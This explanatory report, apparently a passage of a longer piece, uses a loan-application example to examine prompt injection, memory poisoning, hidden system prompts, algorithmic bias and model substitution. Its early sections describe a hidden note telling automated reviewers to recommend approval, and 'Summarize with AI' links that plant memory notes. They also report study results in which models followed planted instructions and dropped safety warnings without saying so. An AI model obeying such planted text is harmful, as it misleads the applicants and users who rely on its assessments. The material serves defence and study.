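The points model reads only four numbers, so a sentence typed into the income field would cause an error message. Suppose the lender instead asks a language model, which can read sentences, to assess the application with a letter from the applicant's employer attached. Someone has added a note in tiny white type at the bottom of the letter, telling automated reviewers that the underwriting team has already cleared this applicant and that they should recommend approval. The employee sees an ordinary letter, but the lender's software extracts all the text and puts it into the same prompt as the lender's instructions. The model may then recommend approval. This is an example of prompt injection, in which someone places text in material that a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction.

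Older technologies had the same weakness, and engineers fixed it by separating commands from content. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so people could whistle commands into the phone. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how a new standard ended this in the 1980s by sending the commands over a different channel. Databases were open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form. A developer can prevent it by marking in advance which part of a query is data, so that the database never executes that part.

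*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix. A database uses separate procedures to run commands and store data, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. The lender's instructions, the credit policy and the employer's letter are all part of the same sequence of tokens. Developers can label each part and train the model to give some parts more weight, but the labels are tokens too, so training makes the model likely to respect them without guaranteeing that it will.

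*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how weak the labels are. The researchers put identical passages inside different labels, such as "user" or "tool output", and trained a simple classifier to recognise each label from the model's internal activity. They then labelled a whole conversation as the user's words, including passages in the style of the model's own reasoning. The classifier still identified those passages as the model's reasoning, with an average probability of 85%, the same as when the labels were right, so the style of the text had outweighed its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. That is a correlation, but it fits the view that models form some representation of who is speaking and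 that outsiders can manipulate it.

Someone other than the applicant can also add text to what the lender's model reads. If the model looks up the applicant's employer online, anyone who can edit a page it finds can do this without access to the lender's systems.

### Links that write to an assistant's memory

The effect of planted text can also outlast the conversation. Many assistants keep notes about their users, such as preferred formats and current projects, and add them to later prompts. In February 2026, Microsoft security researchers reported that companies were using these notes for promotion, a practice the researchers named AI Recommendation Poisoning.

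Attempts to bias an assistant's memory in a company's favor usually start with a "Summarize with AI" button on the company's website. The button is a link that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled message to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that as a note, the note can influence its answers weeks later, when the visitor asks which product to buy and has forgotten the button.

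The researchers reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 distinct prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. One prompt was an instruction for the assistant to remember a financial blog as the place to go for information on cryptocurrency and finance. All the companies were legitimate businesses. Free tools let any website add such a button.

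These numbers are counts of attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the note, or how often a saved note changed an answer. It says only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

Microsoft also says several behaviours reported earlier no longer work in Copilot, its assistant. Copilot filters out known injection patterns, separates the user's instructions from outside content, and lets users view and delete saved memories. Separation probably helps least against these links, because they put their text into the user's own message box, where it looks like the user's request.

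### What a planted note does to later answers

Two later studies measured some of what Microsoft left open. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested how much a single remembered sentence changes an answer. Six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, they always received the same ten search results. When the models had a memory that the user liked to read a certain publisher, the share of answers citing that publisher among their first three sources rose by 33 to 39 percentage points. For GPT-6 Luna and a right-leaning publisher, the share rose from 8% to 58%. A memory that the user kept a houseplant had no detectable effect.

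A user who really had that preference might be happy with the result. But the sentence was the models' only evidence of the preference, so a company that planted it would presumably get the same benefit. Hagar wrote the notes directly into memory, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a link or web page succeeds in planting one.

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested both steps. A user asked a model to summarise a news article containing one line, addressed to AI assistants, about a preference for very short answers without warnings. The model then wrote its own notes about the user. Later, with those notes in memory, it answered everyday questions about health, money, law and safety. Cahyono compared these answers with those given after the same article without the line.

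| Model | Conversations after which it noted a wish for brevity | Change in share of later answers missing a critical point |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | +71 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | +77 points |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 65% | +23 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13% | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | −1 point (within chance) |

The 65% figure for GLM overstates the attack's success, because the user had asked for a two-line summary and GLM also noted a wish for brevity in 45% of the conversations without the planted line.

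In one scenario, a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. Gemini normally began with a warning never to run it indoors or in the garage. After the planted line, its whole answer was "Under an eave or awning." That answer would pass a fact-check, but the user no longer learns about the carbon monoxide risk. In the three models that the line affected, at least 97% of the answers with a missing point gave no sign that anything was missing. On questions that depend on the user's own priorities, such as which type of life insurance to buy, DeepSeek picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 95% of answers, and Gemini did so in 80%. Neither did so with neutral notes.

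The study used a research set-up rather than the companies' own apps, and language models wrote the scenarios and graded the answers. The two grading models agreed on 82% of the critical points, and Cahyono counted a point as missing only if both marked it absent. Grading errors of that size could hardly explain a rise of 70 points in two models and none in two others. The results also show that a model can ignore this particular line, but Luna and Haiku might not ignore a better disguised one.

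### Instructions the user cannot see

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that normally takes priority over it. The model's developer may write one layer, and the deployer can add another. A lender, for example, might instruct the model to keep its assessments short and to be cautious about irregular income. The employee who reads a recommendation to refuse an application may never learn about these instructions, and the lender may not know what the developer's layer contains. Asking the model is not a reliable way to find out, because some developers and deployers instruct it not to reveal the system prompt.

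Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, studied whether it matters if information about the user is in the system prompt or in the user's own message. They tested six commercial models from 2024, a larger and a smaller one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their 50 demographic groups covered ethnicity, politics, religion, union membership, health, and sex and sexual orientation. In the first task, a model learned that the user belonged to one group and then described each of the 50 groups in 200 words. A separate program scored how negative each description was. For each described group j, the researchers calculated

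B_j = (highest negativity for any user) − (lowest negativity for any user),

and averaged this over all the groups. A high value means that the tone of a description depended heavily on who was asking.

The average was higher with the system prompt in five of the six models. The gap was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335, compared with 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.127 for GPT-4o and practically zero for GPT-4o mini. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude described political centrists as people who keep an exploitative system going. When it identified the user as a nationalist, Claude described centrists as lacking courage. When the same identities were in the user's message instead, Claude gave both users nearly the same neutral description.

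The second task was closer to a decision. The models ranked four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, in areas including financial services and healthcare. The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which without ties is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

In an organ-transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked four cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt said that the user was Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message said so. Five of the six pairs of cases are in the same order in both rankings and one is reversed, so Kendall's τ = (5 − 1) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67. In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, stating an identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from those given without any identity than stating it in the user's message did. When the prompts only hinted at the identity through tastes and habits, the larger models showed the opposite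 pattern. The identity was always that of the person asking, not of the people in the cases, so in the lending example an applicant's rank would depend on which employee ran the query.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from placement, because the wording also differed. The user's message contained only "I am" followed by the group, while the system prompt named the group and included an instruction to answer in a way that stayed true to that identity. The experiment is good evidence that one hidden sentence from a deployer can change both descriptions and rankings, but weaker evidence that its position alone does so.

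### How well the defences work

Source labels and separation can work well, but not with every model. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on screening résumés that contained planted instructions. Without protection, three of the four often followed the instructions, at rates of up to about 96%. The best protection combined a warning to the model with marking, in which software replaces every space in the résumé with a special character so that the model can recognise all of the outside text. At best, this brought compliance below 6%. The warning alone was enough for GPT-OSS-120B, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept complying even with both. A lender therefore can't assume that a defence tested on one model will protect another.

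The same experiment also tested what happens when employees exceed their authority. When an unauthorised user told the models to drop a job requirement and shortlist the candidate, they complied 65% of the time if nobody had restricted what users could change. A rule about permissions cut this to 6%, and marking the user's text cut it to about 1%. Three of the four models still carried out every request from authorised users, so the defence didn't work by making them refuse everything.

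All these attacks used fixed wording, so the models look safer in these results than they are. Ye and colleagues cite work in which human testers, who can change their approach after a failure, routinely reached 100% success against models with near-perfect safety scores.

Filters that search for suspicious commands did badly on real résumés. Zhang and colleagues gave three general-purpose detectors 10,000 résumés, 100 of them with hidden text. Two found only 7 and 5 of these. The third found 87, but its precision was 0.9%, so it must have flagged well over 9,000 résumés. Comparing the text that software extracts with the text visible on the page worked much better, and the cheaper of two such methods cost about $0.0001 per résumé. *ResumeShield* (2026) proposes a layered defence that removes hidden material and marks the rest as data. It doesn't require access to the model's internals, so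 a lender that only rents its model could use something similar.

These measures do not stop false information in visible text. If the employer's letter gives a false salary in ordinary black type, the model is supposed to read it and use it. Separating data from instructions protects against commands, so the lender still has to check the salary against another source.

Since some injections will succeed, David C recommends limiting what a successful one can do, using ordinary software that the model can't override. The lender could limit the language model to copying the four numbers from the documents and leave the decision to the points model. A hidden command to approve the loan would then have no effect. A hidden command to report an income of $46,000 instead of $42,000 could still get her to 580, but an employee can check one number against the page far more easily than judge a paragraph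 of reasoning.

Making memory visible and editable helps only if people notice a bad note among many they never asked for. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that the system had made 95.36% of them automatically, without a command from the user. For loan decisions, the lender could switch memory off, since an assessment shouldn't depend on what the employee discussed with the assistant last week.

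Cahyono also tested two ways of limiting the damage when the memory described an anxious user who wanted brevity and the user asked the model to keep it simple. A standing instruction never to leave out important information cut omissions the model didn't disclose to between 2% and 8% of answers. But the model mostly just said that something was missing without supplying it, and the share of Gemini's answers that lacked a critical point fell only from 68% to 58%. Having the models list the essential points before they saw the user's profile restored more of the content in four of the five.

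People can find most of these errors afterwards only if the full input was logged, though logging doesn't prevent any of them. Besides the application form and the recommendation, the log must contain the system prompt, the memory notes and the exact text of every retrieved document, because a web page may change before anyone checks it. Hagar built software that records all of this for an openly available agent program, so a researcher can change one component, run the same question again and compare the answers. Commercial assistants seldom allow that much control.

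Such logs also need protection. Columbia Journalism Review describes an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, in which 28% of the entries contained information that EU privacy law classes as sensitive. A lender that rents its model will also have an incomplete log, because it can record its own system prompt but not the developer's secret one.

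## How does a system become biased when nobody has attacked it?

A lender can have genuine records, an untampered model and honest applicants, and still treat some groups worse than others. The word "bias" covers two different problems. A system makes a systematic error if its predictions about a group tend to be wrong in the same direction, for example if women repay more often than their scores predict. It produces a systematic disadvantage if a group gets worse results, whether or not the predictions are right. If people in a poor district default more often than others and the model predicts this correctly, the lender still refuses more of them, even though the model makes no systematic error about them. Better data or a better model can remove an error, but more accurate predictions don't settle whether a disadvantage is unfair.

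Errors in estimating risk can favour a group that the lender's pricing policy disadvantages. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 personal loans from 2019, made through a US online platform whose software sets prices without human involvement. If the software estimates risk correctly and sets interest rates to match, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, so women were paying too much for the risk they posed. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, less than those to White, Hispanic or Asian borrowers (8.3% to 8.8%), so Black borrowers were paying too little for their risk. But the lender aims for higher returns on loans it considers riskier, and its average target for Black borrowers was among the highest, which put them at a disadvantage as a group.

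### Who is missing and what was recorded

Training fits a model to the people in the data, so the model fits small groups worst. Suppose a lender tests a model on 950 long-settled residents and 50 recent immigrants. It is correct for 90% of the residents and 60% of the immigrants, so its overall accuracy is 88.5%, which looks fine. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias in Burn Care*, a review of the medical literature, describes this pattern in radiology and dermatology, where some image models do worse on darker skin and under-represented groups even when overall accuracy appears high.

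The points model in the running example gives 4 points for each year at the same address. If nearly all the past borrowers were settled residents, a short stay may have been a sign of trouble among them. It may not be a sign of trouble for someone who moved to the country last year, but the model still gives her few points.

Collecting more records helps only if the records are accurate. A pulse oximeter, the clip on a patient's finger that estimates oxygen in the blood, has errors that vary with skin colour. A hospital could include thousands of dark-skinned patients in its training data and still train the model on misleading oxygen readings. The review also mentions laboratory tests used to predict sepsis. If doctors order a test less often for some patients, the gaps in those patients' records reflect the doctors' habits as well as the patients' health.

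Sometimes the recorded outcome is someone's opinion. A hiring model trained on supervisors' ratings learns to predict those ratings, including any prejudice in them, and a policing model trained on arrests partly predicts where the police will look.

### Medical spending as a proxy for medical need

Developers often can't measure what they want to predict, so they use a measurable substitute, called a proxy. The best-known example of a bad proxy comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan. (Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the full paper in a university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.) They studied a commercial program that helps US health systems choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year,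 according to industry estimates.

The researchers had the software's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large hospital, along with their later diagnoses, test results and costs. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for enrolment in the programme, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients.

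The program used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient would cost in the coming year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found little wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably in part because they had worse access to care and less trust in doctors. Using predicted cost to measure need therefore understated how much care Black patients needed.

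To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same hospital's data. All three left out race and differed only in their target. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
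| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, so whether it is less accurate depends on the programme's purpose.

The paper's abstract reports a larger rise, from 17.7% to 46.5%. That result comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used illnesses that the hospital recorded later, which no model could use when making its predictions, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a different target can achieve.

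The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a later method for choosing between targets and reports that the method could identify the less biased one using data from only 1,024 patients.

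A lender could similarly train its model to predict either any late payment or an actual loss. A seasonal worker who pays late every winter but clears the debt every summer is a bad borrower by the first measure and a good one by the second.

### Features that stand in for a protected trait

US law forbids lenders to base decisions on race or sex, so developers leave both out of their models. But an address can predict race fairly well and a first name usually reveals sex, so a model's decisions can still depend on both. If lending staff treated one neighbourhood badly in the past, a model trained on their decisions can repeat the pattern by using postcodes.

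Leaving out a trait can also cause errors. Suppose that of the applicants who score 572, 8% of the women and 12% of the men would default. If there are equal numbers of each, a model that can't distinguish them predicts 10% for everyone, which overstates the women's risk and understates the men's. This can happen even with well-chosen proxies and accurate records, because the groups really differ in a way the permitted inputs don't capture.

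Coots and colleagues think this explains at least part of the profit gaps they found. The lender withheld its own risk score, so they trained a model on the same inputs to imitate it. The imitation overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. When they added race and sex as inputs, the predictions matched actual defaults in every group. The corrected model, which a lender could not legally use, would raise approvals by 1.5 percentage points for women and lower them by 3 points for Black applicants.

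Overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The model ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 66.5% of the time when it excluded race and sex, and 66.7% of the time when it included them. The study could measure profits only on loans that were made, so its test would not detect a lender that refused good applicants from one group for no reason. The researchers also had to infer each borrower's race and sex from names and similar information, because lenders may not collect either for such loans.

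### Language models that read names

A language model that screens applications receives the applicant's name unless someone removes it. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level job postings. Only the names differed within a pair: one was distinctively White and the other distinctively Black, while education and work history were the same. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs and answered only yes or no to a phone interview.

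GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured the White candidate in 953 pairs and the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 510 pairs or 2.12 percentage points. It gave both candidates the same answer in the rest. No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. Several favoured Black names, with the largest gap, 3.01 points, in a small Llama model, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. For sex, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points. An employer could therefore reverse which candidates are disadvantaged just by switching models.

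Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training caused the reversal, but they didn't test this, and only one of the 14 models dates from 2023. Their prompt was also very simple. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six openly available models with differently worded job adverts. Adverts that stressed assertiveness and ambition lowered the scores of female candidates, and adverts with coded exclusionary language lowered the scores of non-White candidates. The main cause was a label stating the candidate's group.

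Lending studies show a similar difference between stating an applicant's race and implying it with a name. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) stated the applicant's race in prompts to models acting as loan officers. With a short prompt, three of the models set interest rates that differed by race by at least 0.131 percentage points, the gap an earlier study had found in actual lending. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used names instead, and its model approved 27.27% of mortgage applications with typically White names and 27.13% with typically Black names. The two studies tested different models, so stating race explicitly may not fully explain the difference in results.

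Names can also mislead a model about other facts. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models on mortgage applications, found systematic bias in how models judged whether applicants with non-English names were foreign. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) warns that the setup of a bias audit can affect the result about as much as the demographic bias it is meant to measure. A lender would learn more from a test with its own prompt and documents than from any published figure.

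### Where the cut-off sits

The threshold can create or remove a disadvantage even if every score stays the same. Suppose that with the lender's threshold of 580, 60% of long-settled applicants and 40% of recent movers get a loan, so the movers' approval rate is 67% of the others'. If the lender lowered the threshold to 540, the rates might be 85% and 75%, and the ratio would rise to 88%. US employment regulators use a rule of thumb that no group's acceptance rate should be below 80% of the highest group's. By that standard, the lender would fail at 580 and pass at 540.

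This ratio is easy to calculate, which is probably why auditors like it. But it measures disadvantage and can't detect error, because a low approval rate may reflect a real difference in repayment.

### People who are refused never show that they would have repaid

Once a lender uses a model, the model's decisions determine what the lender can learn. The applicant with 572 points doesn't get a loan, so the lender will never know whether she would have repaid. When the lender retrains the model next year, the new data will contain borrowers who scored 580 or more and almost nobody who scored less.

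Retraining tends to correct a lending model that is too generous to a group such as recent movers, because some of them default and those defaults enter the training data. If the model is too harsh on them, the lender refuses them and never learns which of them would have repaid. Its reports would still look excellent, since nearly everyone it approved has repaid. The same missing data also hides a poisoning attack that gets good applicants refused.

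The lender could break this loop by approving a small random sample of the applicants just below the threshold. If it lent to 100 of those who scored between 560 and 579 and they repaid as often as borrowers just above 580, the threshold would be too strict or the scores too low. This costs money when some of them default, and some lenders may find it hard to explain why they chose borrowers by lottery.

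### Why the fairness measures conflict

Suppose the lender has removed every error it can find and wants to show that it treats two groups equally. It then has to say what should be equal. The usual measures come from counting four kinds of people: those the model rightly or wrongly predicts will default, and those it rightly or wrongly predicts will repay. Assume that the lender refuses everyone whom the model expects to default. Then

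- the base rate p is the share of the group who would default;
- the positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted;
- the true positive rate, TPR, is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender refuses;
- the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of good borrowers whom the lender refuses.

These four numbers are not independent. In a group of N people, p × N would default, and the lender refuses TPR × p × N of them. Since these make up a fraction PPV of all refusals, the total number of refusals is TPR × p × N ÷ PPV. The rest of the refusals are mistakes, and their number is

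TPR × p × N × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV.

There are (1 − p) × N good borrowers in the group. Dividing the mistakes by this number gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If PPV and TPR are the same in two groups but the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the model's refusals are all correct or it never catches a defaulter. Here are two groups of 1,000 applicants, with PPV and TPR both 0.8.

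| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Refused, and would have defaulted | 400 | 160 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| TPR | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| FPR | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |

In both groups, four out of five refused applicants would have defaulted, so refusals are equally accurate. But applicants who would have repaid are four times as likely to be refused in group A as in group B.

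The lender can equalise the false positive rates, but only with a trade-off. To lower group A's rate to 5% while keeping PPV at 80%, it would have to reduce the TPR to 20% and lend to 400 of the 500 people who will default. Or it could raise group B's rate to 20% by refusing 120 more good borrowers, which would not help anyone in group A and would leave only half of group B's refusals correct.

### How both sides of the COMPAS dispute could be right

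This conflict became famous through COMPAS, a program from Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high risk. Among those who did, Black defendants were about half as likely to have been rated low risk. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was correct about equally often for both groups. Other researchers showed that the scores were calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race.

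Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked these claims on ProPublica's data for 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found them all consistent. ProPublica had compared error rates, while Northpointe had compared predictive values. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, so p/(1 − p) in the formula is about 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for White defendants. With identical PPV and TPR, the false positive rate for Black defendants would still have been about 1.6 times as high. Their TPR was also higher, which widened the gap further.

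Some critics said that ProPublica's cut-off for "high risk", any score above 4, was too low. Chouldechova also found a large gap in error rates with a cut-off of 7, so the lower cut-off doesn't explain the gap.

The formula explains how the gap arose but doesn't justify it. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and shows that unequal false positive rates lead to unequal punishment if courts treat high-risk defendants more harshly. If a high-risk rating led to extra help instead, the same false positive rates would have quite different consequences. The base rates are also open to question. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, some of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing, so a model can be perfectly calibrated to the records and still reflect that bias.

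### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam's welfare department knew all this when it developed Smart Check, a model to decide which benefit applications needed investigation. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports describes its analysis of Smart Check in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city disclosed its code and ran the journalists' tests on real data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. This was unusually open, but the journalists had to trust the results the city sent back, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

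Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city also avoided postcodes because they might stand in for ethnicity. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which had several of the problems described above. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

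The first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show how much depends on the choice of measure.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who should not have been flagged (FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (1 − PPV) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

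On the first three measures, the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, and on the last it treated Dutch applicants worse. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. To reduce the gap, it retrained the model, giving less weight to past cases of non-Western applicants who deserved investigation and more to cases of those who didn't, with the opposite changes for Western applicants. In tests, this removed most of the difference in wrongful flags between the two groups, but it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. It also made things worse for full-time parents, whom the city had not been trying to affect.

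Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the case when it says that such trade-offs are mathematically guaranteed. The formula shows that groups with different base rates can't be equal on every measure at once, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together. Reweighting doesn't add any information about applicants, so it mostly moves errors from one group to another.

The city then used the reweighted model on real applications in a pilot from June to August 2023. (The City of Amsterdam's register of algorithms gives the dates as April to July.) The bias came back in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city had built the model to reduce the number of investigations, but the number mostly went up, and investigators were hardly more likely to find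 a problem than before. In November 2023 the city announced that it would end the pilot.

Investigations probably rose because the training data contained far too many suspicious cases, which made the cut-off of 0.56 too low for ordinary applicants. Raising it would have helped. Nobody has explained why the bias reversed. The applicants in the pilot may have differed from those in the tests, or the reweighting may have fitted chance patterns in the old data. In either case, a bias test on past applications did not predict how the system would treat new ones.

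### Are people any fairer?

A model's bias matters less if the people it replaces are more biased. In a field experiment that Gao and colleagues used as their benchmark, researchers sent about 83,000 applications to large US companies, and employers called back candidates with White names 1.6 percentage points more often than those with Black names. Several language models in the audit had smaller gaps. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because they received a tidy profile and a one-word question rather than a real recruiter's inbox.

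Amsterdam compared Smart Check with its caseworkers on its own cases, which organisations rarely do before they deploy a model. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, while the first version of Smart Check wrongly flagged men and foreigners more often. Replacing the caseworkers with the model would have shifted the bias to different groups, which a single score for the amount of bias would not have shown.

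A deployer also can't assume that a person who reviews the model's output will correct it. In the hospital study, doctors made many of the final decisions, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Enrolling the patients whom the health-based model predicted would be sickest would have raised the share far more than the doctors' review did, to 29.2%.

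Someone with access to a model can test it on thousands of cases and change it, which is much easier than retraining every loan officer in a bank. But a model also repeats its error everywhere it runs. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced manager can try another company, but this doesn't help if that company uses the same software. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most of the largest US companies use, must face class-action claims that it discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The court has not decided whether it did.

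Some remedies work much better than others. Changing a bad target removed most of the bias in the hospital case, because the cause was known and a better measure was available. US lenders are legally required to leave out race and sex, but doing so can leave errors that only those traits would correct. Reweighting worked in Amsterdam's tests but failed in its pilot. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher whom Cursor interviewed in *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that the only way to prevent discrimination is to address its deeper causes, and that preventing fraud might be better than trying to detect it.

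Some of the people Smart Check would have scored did not want the city to build it. The Participation Council, a committee that represents Amsterdam's welfare recipients, persuaded the city to drop age and several other variables, then withdrew from the project. It wrote in March 2022 that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that using an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate. Equal error rates would not have resolved that objection, which was to the scoring itself.

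## How can anyone tell which model made the decision?

A lender that rents a language model sends each application to another company's computers and gets a written assessment back, with a model's name on the bill. The lender may have tested that model for accuracy and bias, but the tests are useful only if the same model writes the assessments. Model substitution occurs when a provider answers a request with a different model or version from the one it named to the customer.

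### Why a name does not settle what runs

Providers often sell a model under two kinds of name. A general name such as GPT-5 refers to whatever version the provider currently offers, while a dated name such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 should refer to a single version. Using the dated name, which engineers call pinning, keeps a lender from testing one version in March and unknowingly using another in June. This works until the provider retires that version.

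A provider can also run the same version at lower precision. In quantization, it stores the parameters with fewer digits, so that the model takes up less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. Suppose the original points model gave 2.2 points for each $1,000 of income, took off 1.8 for each percentage point of debt, and gave 1.1 for each month since the last missed payment and 4.1 for each year at the same address. The applicant would have scored

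500 + (2.2 × 42) − (1.8 × 30) + (1.1 × 36) + (4.1 × 3) = 590.3

and got the loan. Rounding these parameters to whole numbers gives the model in the running example and her score of 572.

Quantization in a language model is much finer than this, and the rounding errors mostly cancel out. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a study of how to detect model substitution, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave several models a standard multiple-choice test. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, got 78.2% right at full precision and 77.8% with 8-bit numbers. Even with averages this close, a particular applicant could get a different answer from the 8-bit version.

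Even with identical parameters, a model can give different answers under different settings. The temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token, and providers may also penalise repetition or add their own system prompt. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that honest providers routinely make such choices, usually without documenting them.

Finally, a request may go to a different model altogether, for instance because the named one is busy or a reseller wants to save money. Customers often buy access through a reseller, also called a relay, which forwards requests to a model's developer or another host. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the prices of 16 models in September 2026. A million output tokens cost $10 from GPT-6 Sol and $0.50 from the smaller GPT-6 Luna. A reseller that billed for Sol but used Luna would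 cut its output cost by 95%.

Routing is acceptable if the customer knows about it. A contract could name a fallback model for busy periods and require the provider to mark each answer that came from it. The lender could then test both models and record which one assessed each applicant. If the provider doesn't disclose the routing, the lender can do neither, even when the motive is harmless, such as balancing the load between servers.

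### What an audit tests

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an auditor can't expect the same text twice. Cai and colleagues therefore define honest service by the whole range of possible answers:

P_actual(y | x) = P_named(y | x) for every prompt x.

Suppose an auditor wants to check whether a rented service uses the model it names. The auditor sends the same application 100 times to the service and 100 times to a trusted copy of that model. The trusted copy recommends approval 70 times, and the service recommends it 40 times. Any single answer could have come from the named model, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

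Under this strict definition, a provider that uses the right model at a different temperature also fails the test, so a failed test is not by itself evidence of another model. In practice, the auditor also has only a sample of answers to a few prompts. The share of honest services that the test wrongly flags therefore matters, as does the share of substitutions that it detects, which statisticians call its power.

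### What the simple methods can detect

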